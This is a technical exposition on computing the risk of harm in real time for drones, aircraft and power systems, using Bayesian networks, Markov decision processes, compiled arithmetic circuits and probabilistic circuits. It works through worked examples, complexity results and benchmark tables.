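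A large system can have a tiny mixing rate even when each part mixes quickly. A yes-or-no variable that flips with probability 0.05 has a mixing rate of 0.1, but a system of fifty such independent variables has a rate below 10⁻¹⁷. Boyen and Koller show that if the approximate belief treats these variables as independent, the single-variable rate applies, even if the true belief contains correlations. For parts that interact, they show that the rate is at least (γ/r)^q, where γ is the mixing rate of the individual parts and each part depends on at most r parts and influences at most q. The bound therefore falls much faster as parts influence more others than as they depend on more others.

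The method was tested on a freeway traffic model whose belief state covers ten variables. Splitting them into two clusters of five that followed the model's structure reduced the time per step from 1.72 to 0.11 seconds on a 1990s workstation. In a typical run of 1,000 steps, the error averaged 0.0007 and peaked at 0.065. The theory gives a mixing rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸ for these clusters, so the guaranteed bound is 25 million times the error of one projection. The theory was more useful for ranking ways to cluster the variables. Three clusters that ignored the structure had an average error of 0.13, about 200 times that of the two clusters.

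A small relative entropy may still be too large for a risk monitor. By a standard inequality, a relative entropy of 0.0007 guarantees only that every event's probability is within about 0.019 of its true value, but the drone's alarm threshold is 0.005. The bound also applies to the average over all observation sequences. Boyen and Koller warn that the error after a very unlikely sequence might be quite large, and dangerous situations often produce unlikely sequences.

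### Choices without probabilities

A designer may have no data on how often a driver ignores an instruction to wait. A Markov decision process (MDP) can leave such probabilities out. In each state, one or more actions are possible, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state, but the actions themselves have no assigned probabilities. A scheduler is a rule that picks the actions, possibly at random and depending on everything that has happened so far.

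Junges and colleagues define the risk after a sequence of observations τ as the maximum over all schedulers σ:

R(τ) = max over σ of Σ Pr_σ(π | τ) × r(last state of π)

Here π ranges over the histories that could have produced τ, and r gives the risk of each state, such as the probability of a crash within a fixed number of steps. The estimate is cautious because it is based on the worst choices that fit the observations.

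In the landing example, the unknown choices are whether the plane makes progress and whether the vehicle is told to wait. After the reports "right", "runway" and "left", one scheduler gives a probability of 0.0001 that the vehicle is on the runway. Another gives 0.0288, most of which comes from the case where the plane is still one zone away.

Filtering now has to track a set of beliefs instead of a single belief. A scheduler that chooses at random produces beliefs that lie between those of other schedulers. Since the risk is a weighted sum, its maximum is always at an extreme belief, one that does not lie between others. The monitor can discard the rest, but there may still be too many extreme beliefs to store.

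Junges and colleagues prove this with a family of MDPs that have a start state and n pairs of states, each with a "high" and a "low" state. The system is in each pair with probability 1/n, and a choice that the observations do not reveal determines whether it is in the high or the low state. Every combination of highs and lows is an extreme belief, so there are 2ⁿ of them. With thirty pairs, the model has 61 states and over a billion extreme beliefs.

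Dropping beliefs that currently carry little risk is unsafe. In an extended version of this family, dropping any belief causes the monitor to underestimate the risk for some continuation of the observations.

Setting small probabilities within a belief to zero can be just as bad. Suppose a vehicle is parked with probability 0.999 and about to enter the runway with probability 0.001, and the monitor rounds the second figure to zero. The next report has probability 0.9 if the vehicle is about to enter and one in a million if it is parked. The correct probability that it is about to enter is now 0.999, but the monitor's figure is still zero. In an example from Junges and colleagues, the next observation is impossible in every state the monitor has kept, which leaves it with no belief. They conclude that the error from this kind of pruning has no upper bound.

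### Unrolling the observations

Junges and colleagues avoid the set of beliefs by turning the problem into one for a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes how likely a system is to reach a given kind of state. Their method builds a new MDP from the original one and the observations:

1. Split each state that can produce several observations into copies that produce one each.
2. Make a copy of every state for each position in the sequence of observations, so that the copies form layers. From the last layer, add a move to "harm" with a probability equal to the state's risk, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and otherwise to "no harm".
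3. If a state does not match the observation for its layer, replace its moves with a restart from the beginning.

The restarts work like rejection sampling. Suppose that, under a fixed scheduler, one pass through the layers matches every observation and ends in harm with probability a, matches every observation and ends without harm with probability b, and otherwise restarts. The probability of eventually reaching harm is then a / (a + b), which is the probability of harm given the observations. The monitor must compute the maximum of this probability over all schedulers, which linear programming can do in polynomial time.

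The method is faster in the worst case because it uses the risk of each final state from the start. It only has to find the best action for each copy of each state, whereas filtering must account for every observation that might still arrive. Junges and colleagues also show that the problem is P-complete, which means it is in P and at least as hard as every other problem in that class. Theorists generally expect parallel processors to speed up such problems only a little.

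Unrolling stores every layer, so its memory use grows at least in proportion to the number of observations. A monitor that updates ten times a second adds 36,000 layers in an hour. Keeping only recent layers would limit memory use, but the calculation would then need a starting point that accounts for everything observed earlier.

### Sizes and times

Junges and colleagues tested both methods on models of landing planes, robots that must recharge before their batteries run out, and robots that must avoid one another. For each model they generated 50 random sequences of up to 500 observations. They ran the tests on one core of a laptop and ended a run if any answer took more than a second. The table shows how many runs were still going after 100 observations and the slowest answer among them at that point.

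| Model | States | Transitions | Filtering | Unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, simple sensor | 20,910 | 114,143 | 50 runs, 0.01 s | 50 runs, 0.11 s |
| Landing, two-state sensor | 41,820 | 308,474 | none | 50 runs, 0.33 s |
| Recharging, two-state sensor | 90,145 | 9,725,277 | 50 runs, 0.23 s | 50 runs, 0.17 s |
| Avoidance, hidden intention | 377,101 | 2,022,295 | 50 runs, 0.02 s | 49 runs, 0.06 s |
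| Avoidance, limited view, small | 1,001 | 5,318 | 26 runs, 0.01 s | 50 runs, 0.02 s |
| Avoidance, limited view, larger | 2,161 | 11,817 | 1 run, 0.01 s | 50 runs, 0.32 s |

A model's total number of states is a poor guide to whether filtering will work. Filtering handled the largest model but almost always failed on one with 2,161 states. Its success depends more on how many states fit the observations and how far the unknown choices can shift probability between them. Unrolling was more reliable, but its slowest answers on both landing models would have missed a 100-millisecond deadline.

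Longer runs were harder for unrolling. On the landing model with the two-state sensor, only 11 of the 50 runs reached 500 observations. A faster, iterative solver completed all 50, taking 0.9 seconds on average for all 500 answers. But on the larger limited-view model, it completed only 35 runs, while the exact solver completed 49. Junges and colleagues explain that unlikely observations make the calculation numerically difficult, especially for iterative solvers.

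### Polynomial in the number of states

A polynomial-time algorithm for monitoring is compatible with the earlier result that the threshold query is PP-complete, because the two results use different measures of input size. For Junges and colleagues, input size is the number of states in the model, while for the Bayesian network results it is the number of entries in the network's probability tables. A model with n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ states, so time polynomial in the number of states can be exponential in the number of variables.

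Nineteen yes-or-no variables would produce more states than the largest model in the table has. The landing models contain one ground vehicle. If a second vehicle could be in any of fifty positions, the model with 41,820 states would grow to about 2 million states, and a third such vehicle would bring it to about 105 million.

Some methods avoid listing states. *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions* (2025) uses barrier functions, functions of a continuous state that bound the probability of reaching an unsafe region. Standard barrier functions give this bound before deployment, and the observation-aware version updates it when an observation shows that the state lies within a certain set.

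### Learning a model with margins

All these methods need transition probabilities, and estimates from data are least reliable for rare events. If a dangerous transition never occurred in 90 visits to a state, a simple count gives it probability zero. Skurka and colleagues instead learn a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability. The resulting interval hidden Markov model represents a set of ordinary hidden Markov models.

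Each interval starts out wide, for example from 0.01 to 0.99, and new data pull both ends towards the observed frequency. If the starting interval counts as much as ten observations, 90 visits without the dangerous transition give

- lower bound: (10 × 0.01 + 0) / (10 + 90) = 0.001
- upper bound: (10 × 0.99 + 0) / (10 + 90) = 0.099

After 990 such visits, the upper bound is still 0.0099.

The monitor returns the highest risk that any model in the set assigns to the observations. In a small example, the system moves to an unsafe state with probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and otherwise to a state that is safe for the next step. Both states produce the same observation, so the monitor returns 0.3. Skurka and colleagues compute this maximum by converting the intervals into an MDP and unrolling it, which takes polynomial time. During learning, they also compute the minimum, here 0.1, and collect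 more data around observation sequences whose minimum and maximum risks are far apart.

A monitor is cautious if its estimate is never below the exact risk given the observations. A monitor that reports the highest risk across a set of models is cautious if the true system is one of them. This requires the learned model to have the right states and every true probability to lie within its interval. Skurka and colleagues prove that the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the amount of data grows without limit, but this does not ensure that they contain the true values when learning stops.

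The benchmarks included landing, avoidance and a game of snakes and ladders. Skurka and colleagues compared their monitor with two that learn from observations without a model of the system. One used regression, and the other used a neural network with conformal prediction, which calibrates its output on separate data. The table gives results for a landing model with 1,170 states, averaged over all alarm thresholds from 0 to 1. Even the ideal monitor has a high average miss rate, because at high thresholds it seldom raises an alarm.

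| Monitor | Missed violations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.725 | 0.164 |
| Interval model | 0.713 | 0.174 |
| Regression | 0.748 | 0.165 |
| Neural network with conformal prediction | 0.383 | 0.503 |

The neural monitor missed the fewest violations but raised about three times as many false alarms as the interval model. Skurka and colleagues attribute its poor accuracy to the design assumption that the system itself behaves deterministically.

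On the small limited-view model, an ordinary hidden Markov model learned by counting underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, usually by a little, while the interval model almost never did. Skurka and colleagues also built a benchmark with fifteen sections that are increasingly hard to reach, so the learner gets little data from some of them. On this benchmark, the ordinary model rated some high-risk sequences as low-risk.

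The interval model was cautious except in one case: it sometimes underestimated the risk in snakes and ladders when the learner did not receive all the variables. On a landing model with 10,760 states, every learned monitor was far from the ideal one, and learning for a model with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. The interval monitor, which Skurka and colleagues had not optimised for speed, took 20 milliseconds per estimate on the larger limited-view model, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary model, 1.6 for the neural monitor and 0.003 for regression.

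### Computing future risk before deployment

A designer can also do the slow model checking in advance. In *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, Van der Maas and Junges (2025) turn the whole monitor into a finite automaton, which only has to look up its next state when an observation arrives. Their method guarantees that the automaton makes no errors relative to the hidden Markov model. However, they prove that checking an automaton for errors is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution.

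Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, split the work between design and operation. Before deployment, they divide the continuous state space into boxes and build an MDP in which a box can lead to any box that some point inside it can reach. A model checker computes, for each box and control command, the lowest probability of staying safe over the next few steps, and they store the results in a table. At runtime, an ordinary filter maintains a belief, and the monitor computes

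probability of safety = Σₛ belief(s) × table entry for s and the current command

Only the table accounts for the worst case over unknown choices, so the filter tracks a single belief instead of a rapidly growing set of beliefs.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the result is conservative, meaning that across all the cases where the monitor gives a 95 per cent chance of safety, the system stays safe in at least 95 per cent of them. This guarantee is weaker than the interval monitor's, which covers each sequence of observations separately, because underconfidence in one kind of situation can offset overconfidence in another.

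The proof assumes that the MDP never overstates safety and that the filter is calibrated, so that states it gives probability 0.2 are the true state 20 per cent of the time. It also assumes that the monitor's estimate adds no information about safety once the true state is known. The boxes make the model of the system's motion conservative by construction. But the model of perception errors comes from simulations and describes average behaviour, so Cleaveland and colleagues could only test the first assumption as a whole.

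The test system was a pair of simulated water tanks with noisy level sensors and a controller that could fill one tank at a time. The monitor had to predict whether a tank would run empty or overflow within ten steps. One did in 74 of 500 runs. The monitor's estimates differed from the observed frequency of safe outcomes by 0.0025 on average when it used the full belief, and by 0.0157 when it used only the mean of the belief.

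The table for the two tanks covered 51,005 starting states (101 water levels for one tank × 101 for the other × 5 combinations of control commands). Computing it took about 24 hours on a server with 80 processors. A third tank would multiply the number of starting states by at least 101, so the computation would take more than three months on the same server, even if each check took no longer.

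## Compiling the model into a circuit before deployment

The landing drone uses the same Bayesian network on every flight, and only the evidence changes. Its designer can therefore do most of the computation for exact inference once, before deployment, and give the drone a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications to run. This sequence, drawn as a graph, is an arithmetic circuit. It gives the exact risk for any set of readings, even if some sensors fail to report, and the number of steps is known in advance.

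### The network as a polynomial

Darwiche (2000), in *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks*, starts by writing the network as a polynomial with two kinds of variable:

- An evidence indicator, λ, for each value of each network variable. It is 1 if that value is consistent with the evidence and 0 otherwise, so all the indicators of an unobserved variable are 1.
- A parameter, θ, for each entry in the probability tables.

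The polynomial has one term for each complete combination of values, and each term is the product of the matching indicators and parameters. For the drone, the term for fog, a person in the zone, a silent detector and harm is

λ(fog) × λ(person) × λ(silent) × λ(harm) × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.3

Adding up all the terms gives the probability of the evidence, because the indicators turn every term that contradicts it into zero.

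The drone's polynomial has 16 terms, but a network of fifty yes-or-no variables has about 10¹⁵, so the polynomial is only useful in a factored form. For the drone, one such form is

λ(person) × 0.05 × A₁ × B₁ + λ(nobody) × 0.95 × A₂ × B₂

where

- A₁ = λ(fog) × 0.2 × [λ(alarm) × 0.6 + λ(silent) × 0.4] + λ(clear) × 0.8 × [λ(alarm) × 0.95 + λ(silent) × 0.05]
- A₂ = λ(fog) × 0.2 × [λ(alarm) × 0.1 + λ(silent) × 0.9] + λ(clear) × 0.8 × [λ(alarm) × 0.02 + λ(silent) × 0.98]
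- B₁ = λ(harm) × 0.3 + λ(no harm) × 0.7
- B₂ = λ(harm) × 0.001 + λ(no harm) × 0.999

Evaluating the 16 terms separately takes 127 additions and multiplications, while the factored form takes 35.

A compiler can find a factored form by running variable elimination with one change. Wherever the ordinary method would add or multiply two numbers, the compiler instead creates a node labelled "+" or "×" and links it to the two inputs. The last node it creates is the root of the circuit, which outputs the probability of the evidence. The circuit's size is proportional to the number of variables and exponential in the width of the elimination order. Park and Darwiche show in *A Differential Semantics for Jointree Algorithms* that the junction-tree method is a special case of this approach, so compiling this way does not by itself avoid exponential growth with treewidth.

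### One pass up and one pass down

To compute the drone's risk when the detector raises no alarm, the monitor sets λ(alarm) to 0 and every other indicator to 1, then evaluates the circuit from the inputs to the root. It can repeat the calculation with λ(no harm) also set to 0.

| Part of the circuit | No alarm | No alarm, and harm |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| A₂ | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| B₁ | 1 | 0.3 |
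| B₂ | 1 | 0.001 |
| Root | 0.9218 | 0.0027 |

Dividing the second root value by the first gives 0.0029, as before.

A pass back down the circuit makes the second evaluation unnecessary. It uses the chain rule to compute the derivative of the root with respect to every node, starting with a derivative of 1 at the root. An addition node passes its derivative unchanged to each input, and a multiplication node passes each input its derivative times the values of the other inputs. A node that feeds into several others adds up the derivatives it receives from them.

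In the drone's circuit, B₁ gets 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.006 and B₂ gets 0.95 × 0.964 = 0.9158. The derivative for λ(harm) is 0.006 × 0.3 + 0.9158 × 0.001 = 0.0027, which matches the table. The pass also gives 0.175 for λ(fog), so the probability of fog given no alarm is 0.175 / 0.9218, or about 0.19. In general, two passes are enough to compute the posterior probability of every variable in the network, in time proportional to the size of the circuit.

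The derivatives with respect to the table entries show how much each entry affects the result. Darwiche uses them to calculate how far an entry would have to change to reverse a decision. A similar calculation for the drone shows that, with no alarm, the risk stays below the 0.005 threshold as long as the prior probability of a person is below about 0.098. The designer assumed 0.05, so landing would still be the right decision if the true prior were almost twice as high.

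### Circuits smaller than treewidth predicts

Variable elimination treats all tables of the same size alike, whatever numbers they contain. Chavira and Darwiche obtain much smaller circuits by using patterns in the numbers, which they call local structure (*On probabilistic inference by weighted model counting*, 2008). These patterns include zeros, repeated values and context-specific independence, where one variable affects another only when a third has a certain value.

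Suppose a monitor tracks smoke across a 50-by-50 grid of cells. Whether a cell contains smoke depends only on the cell to its west in a west wind, and only on the cell to its north in a north wind. Each cell therefore has the wind and two neighbouring cells as parents. The graph contains the whole grid, so its treewidth is at least 50, and the junction-tree method would need at least the 178 years calculated earlier. But once the wind is fixed, the grid splits into 50 separate chains. A circuit with one branch for each wind direction needs only about 50,000 operations, which take 50 microseconds at a billion a second. The circuit is exact for any readings, even if the wind is unknown.

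The compiler that Chavira and Darwiche use finds such splits automatically:

1. It encodes the network as a logical formula with a variable for each indicator and each table entry. The clauses make exactly one indicator true for each network variable, and make an entry true exactly when its indicators are. Each entry's weight is its probability, so the weighted model count of the formula is the probability of the evidence.
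2. It picks a variable, considers the cases where it is true and where it is false, and simplifies the formula in each case.
3. If the remaining clauses fall into groups that share no variables, it handles each group separately.
4. If it meets a group that it has already solved, it reuses the result.

The case distinctions become additions and the separate groups become multiplications. A zero in a table becomes a short clause that rules out a combination of values, which often settles other variables at once. Equal entries in the same table can share one logical variable, with a small change to the encoding. In the Pathfinder network, sharing reduced the number of variables for entries other than 0 and 1 from 42,946 to 2,186.

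Some of the reported networks came from templates, like the traffic models described earlier. The table shows four sizes of one template, with running times from the mid-2000s. Online time is the time taken to compute the probability of the evidence and the posteriors of all variables. The junction-tree method failed on all four sizes.

| Network | Variables in the largest bag | Time to compile | Edges in the circuit | Online time |
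|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students 03-12 | 59 | 1 minute | 113,876 | 0.02 s |
| Students 04-16 | 101 | 3 minutes | 815,461 | 0.09 s |
| Students 05-20 | 148 | 7 minutes | 5,236,257 | 1.8 s |
| Students 06-24 | 233 | 33 minutes | 36,450,231 | 13 s |

A table for 101 yes-or-no variables would have more than 10³⁰ entries, yet the circuit for the second network would barely meet a deadline of 100 milliseconds. Each circuit is about seven times as large as the one before it, and the two larger ones would miss that deadline by a wide margin on the same hardware.

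These results are consistent with the treewidth lower bounds, which apply to algorithms that must handle arbitrary probability tables. If smoke in each cell depended on both neighbours at once, with no pattern in the probabilities, fixing the wind would not break up the grid. Chavira and Darwiche tested how much the speedup depends on the probability values by replacing every table entry with a random one while keeping the graphs the same. The table shows how many times faster the circuits ran online than the junction-tree method in separate experiments with the original and the random probabilities.

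| Network | Original tables | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| bm-5-3 | 1,815 | 0.84 |
| mm-3-8-3 | 1,182 | 0.84 |
| students-3-2 | 800 | 0.53 |
| water | 108 | 1.12 |
| munin4 | 18 | 0.95 |

With random tables, the advantage disappeared or even reversed. The same could happen when a designer estimates probabilities from data, because small random differences between estimates remove repeated values, and smoothing removes zeros.

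### Models with no small circuit

Compilation moves work from the flight to the design stage, but it can't always make the circuit small. The argument for this uses one network for each number n, built so that the evidence selects a logical formula:

1. Add n fair coins, as in the network for a 3SAT formula.
2. List every possible clause of three literals on different coins. For 20 coins there are 9,120.
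3. Give each clause an on–off switch that the monitor can observe, and a node that is true if the switch is off or the coins satisfy the clause.
4. Join the clause nodes with a chain of AND nodes that ends in an output.

Any 3SAT formula with n variables and three different variables in each clause corresponds to a setting of the switches under which the output has a probability above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The compiled circuit only adds and multiplies non-negative numbers, so replacing addition with "or" and multiplication with "and" gives a logic circuit that decides satisfiability for all such formulas.

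The network's size grows only as the cube of n. If its arithmetic circuits also grew polynomially, every problem in NP would have polynomial-size logic circuits and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, which theorists consider very unlikely. This argument concerns the circuit's size, so it holds however long the compiler runs.

Like the earlier hardness results, this one concerns a growing family of networks and does not predict the size of the circuit for a particular drone. The practical way to find out is to run a compiler. In Chavira and Darwiche's experiments, the networks diabetes, mildew and munin1 compiled only after the encoding took account of repeated values and other structure, and mildew then took about two hours. Compilation may also fail because of the type of circuit. Standard compilers produce sums whose terms exclude one another, a property called determinism, and *On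 Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (2017) proves that dropping this requirement can make circuits exponentially smaller.

If the full circuit is too large, the designer can fix some of the evidence before compiling. A drone's equipment, for example, does not change during a flight. Fixed values simplify the formula, but the resulting circuit works only when those values hold. Chavira and Darwiche report that only one of five difficult genetics networks compiled without fixed evidence, while all five compiled in less than seven minutes with it.

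Another option is to run the compiler's case analysis during operation, without storing a circuit. This usually takes less memory and can use the current readings to simplify the formula, but it repeats the work for every new set of readings. On one group of grid networks, this analysis took 761 seconds on average, while evaluating the compiled circuits took about one second.

### Diagnosing a spacecraft's power system

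NASA's Ames Research Center tested compiled circuits on ADAPT, a ground-based electrical power system like those in aircraft and spacecraft. It has three batteries and two banks of loads, such as lamps, fans and pumps, connected by relays and circuit breakers. *Diagnosing Faults in Electrical Power Systems of Spacecraft and Aircraft* (Mengshoel, Darwiche and colleagues, 2008) explains that real-time operating systems in aircraft require each task to declare a worst-case execution time, which is unknown for many inference algorithms.

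Engineers describe the system in a simple language, listing each component, its failure probability and its neighbours. A program converts the description into a Bayesian network, and a compiler turns the network into a circuit. For example, a relay with a position sensor becomes five variables in the network: the command, the relay's health, whether it is closed, the sensor's health and the sensor's reading.

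Suppose the relay and its sensor each have a probability of 0.0005 of being stuck open. If the command is to close and the sensor reads "open", the two faults are equally likely. The monitor needs other readings, such as whether a lamp behind the relay is warm, to tell them apart.

*Probabilistic Model-Based Diagnosis*, by Mengshoel, Chavira and colleagues, uses a full network of 503 nodes and 579 edges, in which 128 variables describe the health of components and sensors. The paper compares inference methods on 200 simulated sets of readings, with times measured in milliseconds on a 1.83 GHz PC.

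| Method | Query | Mean | Standard deviation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable elimination | MPE | 20.13 | 1.55 | 40.21 |
| Circuit | MPE | 0.26 | 0.20 | 2.54 |
| Junction tree | All posteriors | 11.01 | 4.10 | 65.34 |
| Circuit | All posteriors | 0.79 | 0.70 | 5.92 |

The circuit found the most probable explanation (MPE) about 76 times faster than variable elimination. It computed all posterior probabilities, which a risk monitor would need, 14 times faster than the junction-tree method.

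Mengshoel and colleagues also describe the circuit's times as more predictable. The times varied less in absolute terms, but the circuit's standard deviation for MPE was 77 per cent of its mean, compared with 8 per cent for variable elimination. The circuit does essentially the same arithmetic for every set of readings, so much of the variation probably came from the PC and its operating system, Windows XP. The maximum of 2.54 milliseconds is the slowest time observed, not a guaranteed upper limit.

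In the earlier tests on real data, with a network of 434 nodes, the slowest complete step took about 13 milliseconds, including converting measurements into evidence. This is well within the half second between ADAPT's readings. The junction-tree method would also have been fast enough for this network. ADAPT therefore shows that circuits make inference faster on a realistic model, but its network did not require one.

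The engineers then inserted faults into the real system in 16 scenarios, with up to three faults each. The diagnosis matched the inserted faults exactly in 10 scenarios and partly in the other 6. In one of the 10, the inserted fault was in a relay's position sensor, but the listed diagnosis was a fault in the relay itself.

Most of the partial matches involved continuous faults, such as a drifting sensor or one stuck at an unusual value. The model divides each sensor's readings into two to four ranges and can't represent such faults exactly:

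- It diagnosed a noisy current sensor as stuck at a high reading, and missed another that was stuck at 100.
- It missed a fan-speed sensor stuck at −10 revolutions per minute, because that reading fell into the same range as 0 and the fan was off.
- A lamp had failed but was still warm, so its temperature counted as "on". A second lamp's temperature sensor had failed at a low reading. The model concluded that the second lamp had failed.

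The first lamp's falling temperature would have revealed the fault, but the network used only one set of readings at a time. In another scenario, a relay was stuck open and a fan-speed sensor behind it was stuck at zero. The open relay had cut power to the fan, so a healthy sensor would also have read zero. A single fault was therefore the more probable explanation, and exact inference correctly selected it.

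### Running the circuit beside temporal-logic monitors

R2U2, a monitoring tool for drones and other machines, can run compiled networks on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can configure. It reads signals from the aircraft without changing the flight software, which could otherwise need certifying again. Schumann, Moosbrugger and Rozier report in *Runtime Analysis with R2U2* that the tool's algorithms use no dynamic memory and have known bounds on their running time.

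The tool handles time outside the Bayesian network. Temporal-logic monitors check rules such as "after the take-off command, the aircraft must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds". Each rule has two monitors. One reports true, false or "maybe" at every clock tick, and the other gives a final verdict as soon as the data determine it. Filters remove noise and estimate trends. The network uses these results as evidence, so it does not have to track a belief that grows over time, but it can't use patterns that no rule or filter captures.

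Schumann, Rozier and colleagues tested an early version of the system in *Towards Real-time, On-board, Hardware-supported Sensor and Software Health Management*, using data from Swift, an electric NASA aircraft with a wingspan of 13 metres. One network compares a laser altimeter, a barometric altimeter and the inertial sensors, each of which indicates whether the aircraft is climbing or descending. The prior probability that the laser altimeter is healthy is 0.7. With the published tables, this probability rises to 0.82 if all three sensors indicate a climb. If only the laser altimeter indicates a descent, the probability falls to 0.03, while the probability that the barometric altimeter is healthy stays at about 0.91.

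The system detected a temporary failure of the laser altimeter in flight data from the Swift aircraft. Engineers ran this test on the ground by replaying the recorded data.

The chip could evaluate the altimeter network once every 1.5 milliseconds. ADAPT's far larger circuit took less time on a PC, so the chip's benefits are its predictable timing and its separation from the flight computer. The chip stored probabilities as 18-bit fixed-point numbers. Even if all 18 bits are used for the fraction, the smallest positive value is about 4 in a million, so a risk of one in a million would round to zero. A monitor for rare harms would need more bits or a different number format. Darwiche shows how to bound the rounding error during the downward pass if the error at each step is small relative to the result.

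Fast inference does not guarantee early detection. In a simulation, an almost full file system delayed messages to an aircraft's controls, which made the aircraft oscillate after about 30 seconds. The computed probability that the software was healthy did not fall substantially until more than 100 seconds had passed. No component had reported an error, so the network had to infer the problem from its effects.

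### When something new enters the scene

A circuit has inputs only for the variables that the designer included. Suppose cattle wander into the drone's landing zone. The network has a variable for people but none for animals, so the monitor cannot enter the cattle as evidence. If the person detector does not trigger, the computed risk is still 0.0029.

Other changes are easier to prepare for. If the number of vehicles varies, the designer can compile a network with slots for ten, each with a variable for whether the slot is occupied. This makes the circuit larger, and it still cannot represent an eleventh vehicle. If only the probabilities change, the monitor can put new numbers into the same circuit, provided the compiler has not used the old ones to simplify it. For example, if the compiler assumed that vehicles can collide only when their paths cross, the circuit has no terms for other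 collisions, and giving them a positive probability requires a new circuit.

Adding a new kind of object to the model requires new variables, new probability tables and another run of the compiler. R2U2 can load a newly compiled model without regenerating the chip's configuration, but someone must first build the model, and compiling it may take minutes or hours. The safest substitute during the flight is a variable for "unrecognised object", included in the model from the start and given a high probability of harm. This helps only if the perception system reports that something is there.

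## Probabilistic circuits and the queries they make fast

A designer who cannot compile a Bayesian network into a small enough circuit can start from a circuit instead. A probabilistic circuit is a graph of sums, products and simple distributions that defines a joint distribution without a Bayesian network. A program can learn one from recorded data and limit its size to fit the latency budget. The monitor then gets exact answers about the learned distribution, which may differ from the true one. A few rules about how the nodes are combined determine which queries the circuit can answer quickly.

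### Input, product and sum nodes

Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, builds circuits from three kinds of node:

- An input node holds a simple distribution, usually over one variable, such as a 0.3 probability of harm or a bell curve for altitude.
- A product node multiplies its inputs, which amounts to treating them as independent.
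- A sum node multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights are non-negative and add up to one, so the node represents a mixture of the distributions below it.

The scope of a node is the set of variables it depends on. The root covers all the variables and outputs the joint probability.

The landing drone's compiled circuit takes this form once its table entries become weights and input distributions. The root is a sum node with weight 0.05 for a person in the zone and 0.95 for nobody. Each weight applies to a product node that multiplies three parts: an input node that fixes whether a person is there, a part for fog and the detector, and the distribution of harm.

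The independence holds only within a branch. If a person is known to be in the zone, the detector's output does not change the probability of harm. Across the whole circuit, an alarm raises the probability of harm because it makes the branch with a person more likely. A single sum node that mixes fully independent components can approximate any distribution, although it may need an impractical number of them.

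### Smoothness and decomposability

A circuit is smooth if all the inputs of each sum node have the same scope. The monitor can then sum out an unobserved variable z separately in each input:

Σ_z [θ₁f₁(y, z) + θ₂f₂(y, z)] = θ₁ Σ_z f₁(y, z) + θ₂ Σ_z f₂(y, z)

In practice, the input nodes for z output 1, like the evidence indicators of an unobserved variable in a compiled circuit. This shortcut fails if f₂ does not depend on z. For a yes-or-no z, the true sum includes f₂ twice, once for each value, but the circuit includes it only once. Multiplying f₂ by a node for z fixes this, and Peharz calls smoothness "a bit of a cosmetic property" because such repairs are nearly always possible.

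The weights must also be constants so that they can be moved outside the sum over z. Sidheekh and Natarajan (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations*, study sum nodes that pick a component based on which of several reference points is nearest to the input. These nodes adapt better to local patterns in the data, but exact calculation becomes intractable because summing out a variable involves regions with slanted boundaries. Sidheekh and Natarajan either restrict the regions to match the circuit's products, which restores exact inference, or compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds.

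A circuit is decomposable if the inputs of each product node have no variables in common. A sum over all the variables then splits into separate sums:

Σ_{y,z} g(y) h(z) = [Σ_y g(y)] × [Σ_z h(z)]

If y and z each stand for 25 yes-or-no variables, the left side has about 10¹⁵ terms, while the two sums on the right have 34 million each. Product nodes further down split these sums again, until each sum covers a single variable.

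Suppose instead that a product node multiplied an input for "person" by an input for "nobody". The product should always be 0, because both can't be true. But if the monitor can't determine whether a person is there, both inputs output 1, and the circuit gives full weight to an impossible case.

With both properties, one upward pass gives any marginal probability in time proportional to the number of edges. Conditioning changes only the weights and the input nodes. At each sum node, the monitor multiplies each input's weight by the probability of the evidence under that input, then rescales the weights to add up to one. When the drone's detector raises no alarm, the root's weights change from 0.05 and 0.95 to 0.0065 and 0.9935, while the distribution of harm within each branch stays the same. The risk is again 0.0029.

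Means and covariances follow from similar passes. So does the distribution of a count, such as how many of ten vehicles brake. Each node passes up a list with the probability of every possible count among its own vehicles. A sum node averages the lists of its inputs using its weights, and a product node with two inputs combines their lists by

Pr(k) = Σ_j Pr₁(j) × Pr₂(k − j)

The lists have at most eleven entries, so "at least five of ten" takes only modestly more work than an ordinary marginal.

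### Determinism

A circuit is deterministic if, for every complete assignment, at most one input of each sum node is non-zero. The drone's circuit qualifies, because a person is either in the zone or not. A sum with only one non-zero term equals its largest term, so a maximum can replace it:

max_x Σᵢ θᵢfᵢ(x) = maxᵢ [θᵢ max_x fᵢ(x)]

In a deterministic circuit, one upward pass finds the most probable explanation (MPE). Sum nodes keep the input with the highest weighted probability, and product nodes combine the best assignments of their inputs. *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (2023) lists maximisation as tractable for any deterministic circuit.

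On a circuit that is not deterministic, the same procedure can return the wrong explanation. Suppose a monitor tracks two sensors, where 1 means that a sensor works and 0 that it has failed. Its circuit is a sum of three components:

| Component | Weight | Likeliest assignment | Its probability in the component | Weighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.4 | (1,1) | 1 | 0.40 |
| Power fault | 0.3 | (0,0) | 0.9 | 0.27 |
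| Wiring fault | 0.3 | (0,0) | 0.9 | 0.27 |

Replacing the sum with a maximum selects the first row and returns (1,1), so the monitor would report that both sensors work. But both have probably failed, because (0,0) has probability 0.27 + 0.27 = 0.54, which leaves at most 0.46 for (1,1).

The procedure found the most likely combination of a component and an assignment, although the question was only about the assignment. The component acts as a hidden variable that the calculation should have summed out, so finding the most likely assignment is a marginal MAP problem, which is NP-hard in general. Merging the two faults into one component with weight 0.6 would give the right answer here, but a learned circuit may spread one explanation over thousands of components, with no easy way to merge them.

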